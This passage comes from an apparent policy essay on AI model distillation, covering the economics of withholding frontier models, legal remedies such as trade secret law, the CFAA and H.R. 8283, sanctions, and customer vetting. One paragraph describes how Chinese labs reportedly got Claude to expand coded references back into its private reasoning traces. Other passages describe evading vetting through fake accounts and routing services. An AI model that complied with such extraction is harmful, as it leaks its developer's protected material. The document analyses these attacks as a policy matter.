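Either way, the company earns $24 billion. Withholding access therefore has to lengthen the lead by four months to pay for itself. Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point a good deal:

| Change to the example | Lead needed with products |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Products earn $2.5 billion a month | 9.6 months |
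| Costs take 40% of access revenue but 20% of product revenue | 9 months |
| Products take three months to build and earn nothing until then | 15 months |
| Both strategies still earn $1 billion a month after the lead ends | 16 months |

Revenue after the lead ends can matter more than the length of the lead. API customers can switch to a cheaper model fairly easily, while a business that has moved its accounts or designs into a program may stay for years. Suppose that once competitors catch up, products still earn $1.5 billion a month and access only $0.5 billion. Over two years, access would bring in $32 billion, while products would bring in $40 billion even if the lead stayed at 8 months. In that case, Kantrowitz's strategy makes commercial sense whether or not it prevents any copying.

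If customers aren't that loyal, the company has to consider how much withholding output could extend its lead. Withholding can't extend it beyond the time competitors would need to catch up without copying. If they would need 10 months in the original example, products would earn $20 billion, and the company would give up $4 billion to delay competitors by two months. A company that cared only about profit wouldn't do this. A government that thought the delay was worth $2 billion a month could require the company to withhold output or pay it to do so.

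The example's 8-month lead is also longer than usual. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on average in May 2026, and American rivals are often closer. If the nearest rival is three months behind, withholding has to delay it another six weeks to break even. American companies may copy each other too, since Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. But they have enough computing power and staff that losing a competitor's output might not delay them that long.

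A developer with a narrow lead is more tempted to keep its model for its own products, but doing so would do little to limit the spread of AI capabilities, because another company will soon sell a similar model.

### What customers and the public would lose

Kantrowitz expects that keeping the best models private would destroy most of the labs' API revenue. It would also hurt the software companies that build on those APIs, because they would have to compete against a better model than any they could buy.

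Outsiders would find it harder to check what the models can do. Independent researchers discover many of a model's faults by using it, and they can't do that with a system like Isomorphic's IsoDDE. A company can still give selected testers access. Shevlane suggests that approved researchers could upload a test, which the developer would run on the private model. Anthropic now gives METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Such evaluators can see much more than an ordinary customer can, but there are few of them, and the company can choose who they are unless a law requires it to admit them.

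The strongest objection to selling results instead of access is that it could concentrate power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea of keeping the best models private, saying in an interview quoted by Big Technology that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." Altman has a commercial reason to object, since OpenAI sells access to a very large number of customers, but the concern doesn't depend on who raises it. If only one company could use the best model for software, drugs and research, it might come to dominate several industries.

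Shevlane answered a milder form of this objection by distinguishing two meanings of democratization. Publishing a model lets people use it as they like, but gives them no say in how others use it. A government or an independent body can set rules for everyone if the model stays with its developer. Shevlane also doubted that wide availability always helps the weak. When handcuffs become easier to buy, for example, the police benefit most, because only they have the legal power to arrest people.

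Shevlane's argument supports a controlled API better than it supports selling only results. He had in mind a service open to many users, who would still benefit from the tool directly. If the company keeps the tool for itself, public rules have to cover much more, such as which problems the company works on and what it may charge.

Governments have already begun to decide who gets the most capable models. In 2026, US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to some American organizations only after the government approved. This shifts power from the company to officials rather than spreading it widely.

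### Copying and the law

The law might prevent some of the copying that product design can't. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that the law should target illegitimate access and not treat a model's output as its developer's property.

Existing intellectual property rights offer weak protection against distillation. US copyright protects a text only if a human contributed enough to it, which rules out most AI output. Distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes, but the defendant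 had allegedly taken much of a private database.

Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is more promising. Breaking a website's terms doesn't generally violate the act. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a violation depends on whether the user was allowed into the part of the system they entered, not on why they wanted the information. But a company that returns under a false name after a ban may be breaking the law. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records.

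Two facts in Sokhansanj's July analysis have since changed. Sokhansanj cited DeepSeek's small number of exchanges with Claude as a sign that a leading Chinese lab might not need much distillation, but Anthropic later reported a far larger DeepSeek campaign. Sokhansanj also wrote that a trade secret case would look different if distillers could get private reasoning traces, and that nothing showed they had. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained them. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning, which the API uses to look up the full trace when a conversation continues. The two companies saved these references and, in new conversations, got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning.

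If that account is right, a trade secret claim is stronger than it seemed in July. Selling results should strengthen such claims further, because the company would keep its model's reasoning, tool calls and failed attempts secret from everyone.

### H.R. 8283 and sanctions

Foreign companies can often ignore an American court, so Congress has considered sanctions. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 15, 2026. The bill would have the Secretary of State identify foreign companies that are extracting capabilities from closed American models and publish a list of them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The government could then restrict exports to those companies or freeze their American assets.

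The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week later by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A more modest bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

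The US government can start penalizing Chinese companies for distillation without a new law. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of companies to which Americans can't export certain goods without a license. The department needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. If the companies kept distilling, the government could cut them off from American cloud computing and, as a final step, freeze their assets. Just Security warns that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

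Zhipu's record suggests that the first step would do little on its own. Commerce put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, and Anthropic says Zhipu was copying Claude on a large scale 17 months later. The listing wasn't a punishment for distillation, so Zhipu couldn't expect to get off the list by stopping. But a listed company can still buy access through resellers under other names, and some listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks.

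### Knowing who the customer is

Sanctions and selective sales require a company to know who is using its model. Anthropic now asks some users to prove their identity, such as those who seem to be reselling Claude or working from a country where it isn't available, and bans those who fail. This won't catch every copier, because a reseller can recruit people with real documents, but it should make 20,000 fake accounts more expensive to run.

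Anthropic can't check everyone, because many customers reach Claude through other companies. Amazon's cloud service sells access to Claude and promises not to share customers' requests or Claude's answers with Anthropic. Routing services such as OpenRouter forward requests from many users to many models. CNAS points out that a copier who spreads requests across several such services shows each one only a small part of the campaign. Sokhansanj wants antitrust guidance or legislation that would let the companies compare what they see.

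Anthropic could vet the roughly 200 organizations in the first two rounds of Mythos access because it could deal with each one directly. When a model is on general sale, cloud providers are responsible for much of the vetting. They have less reason to be strict, since they also host Chinese open-weight models and earn money whichever model customers choose.
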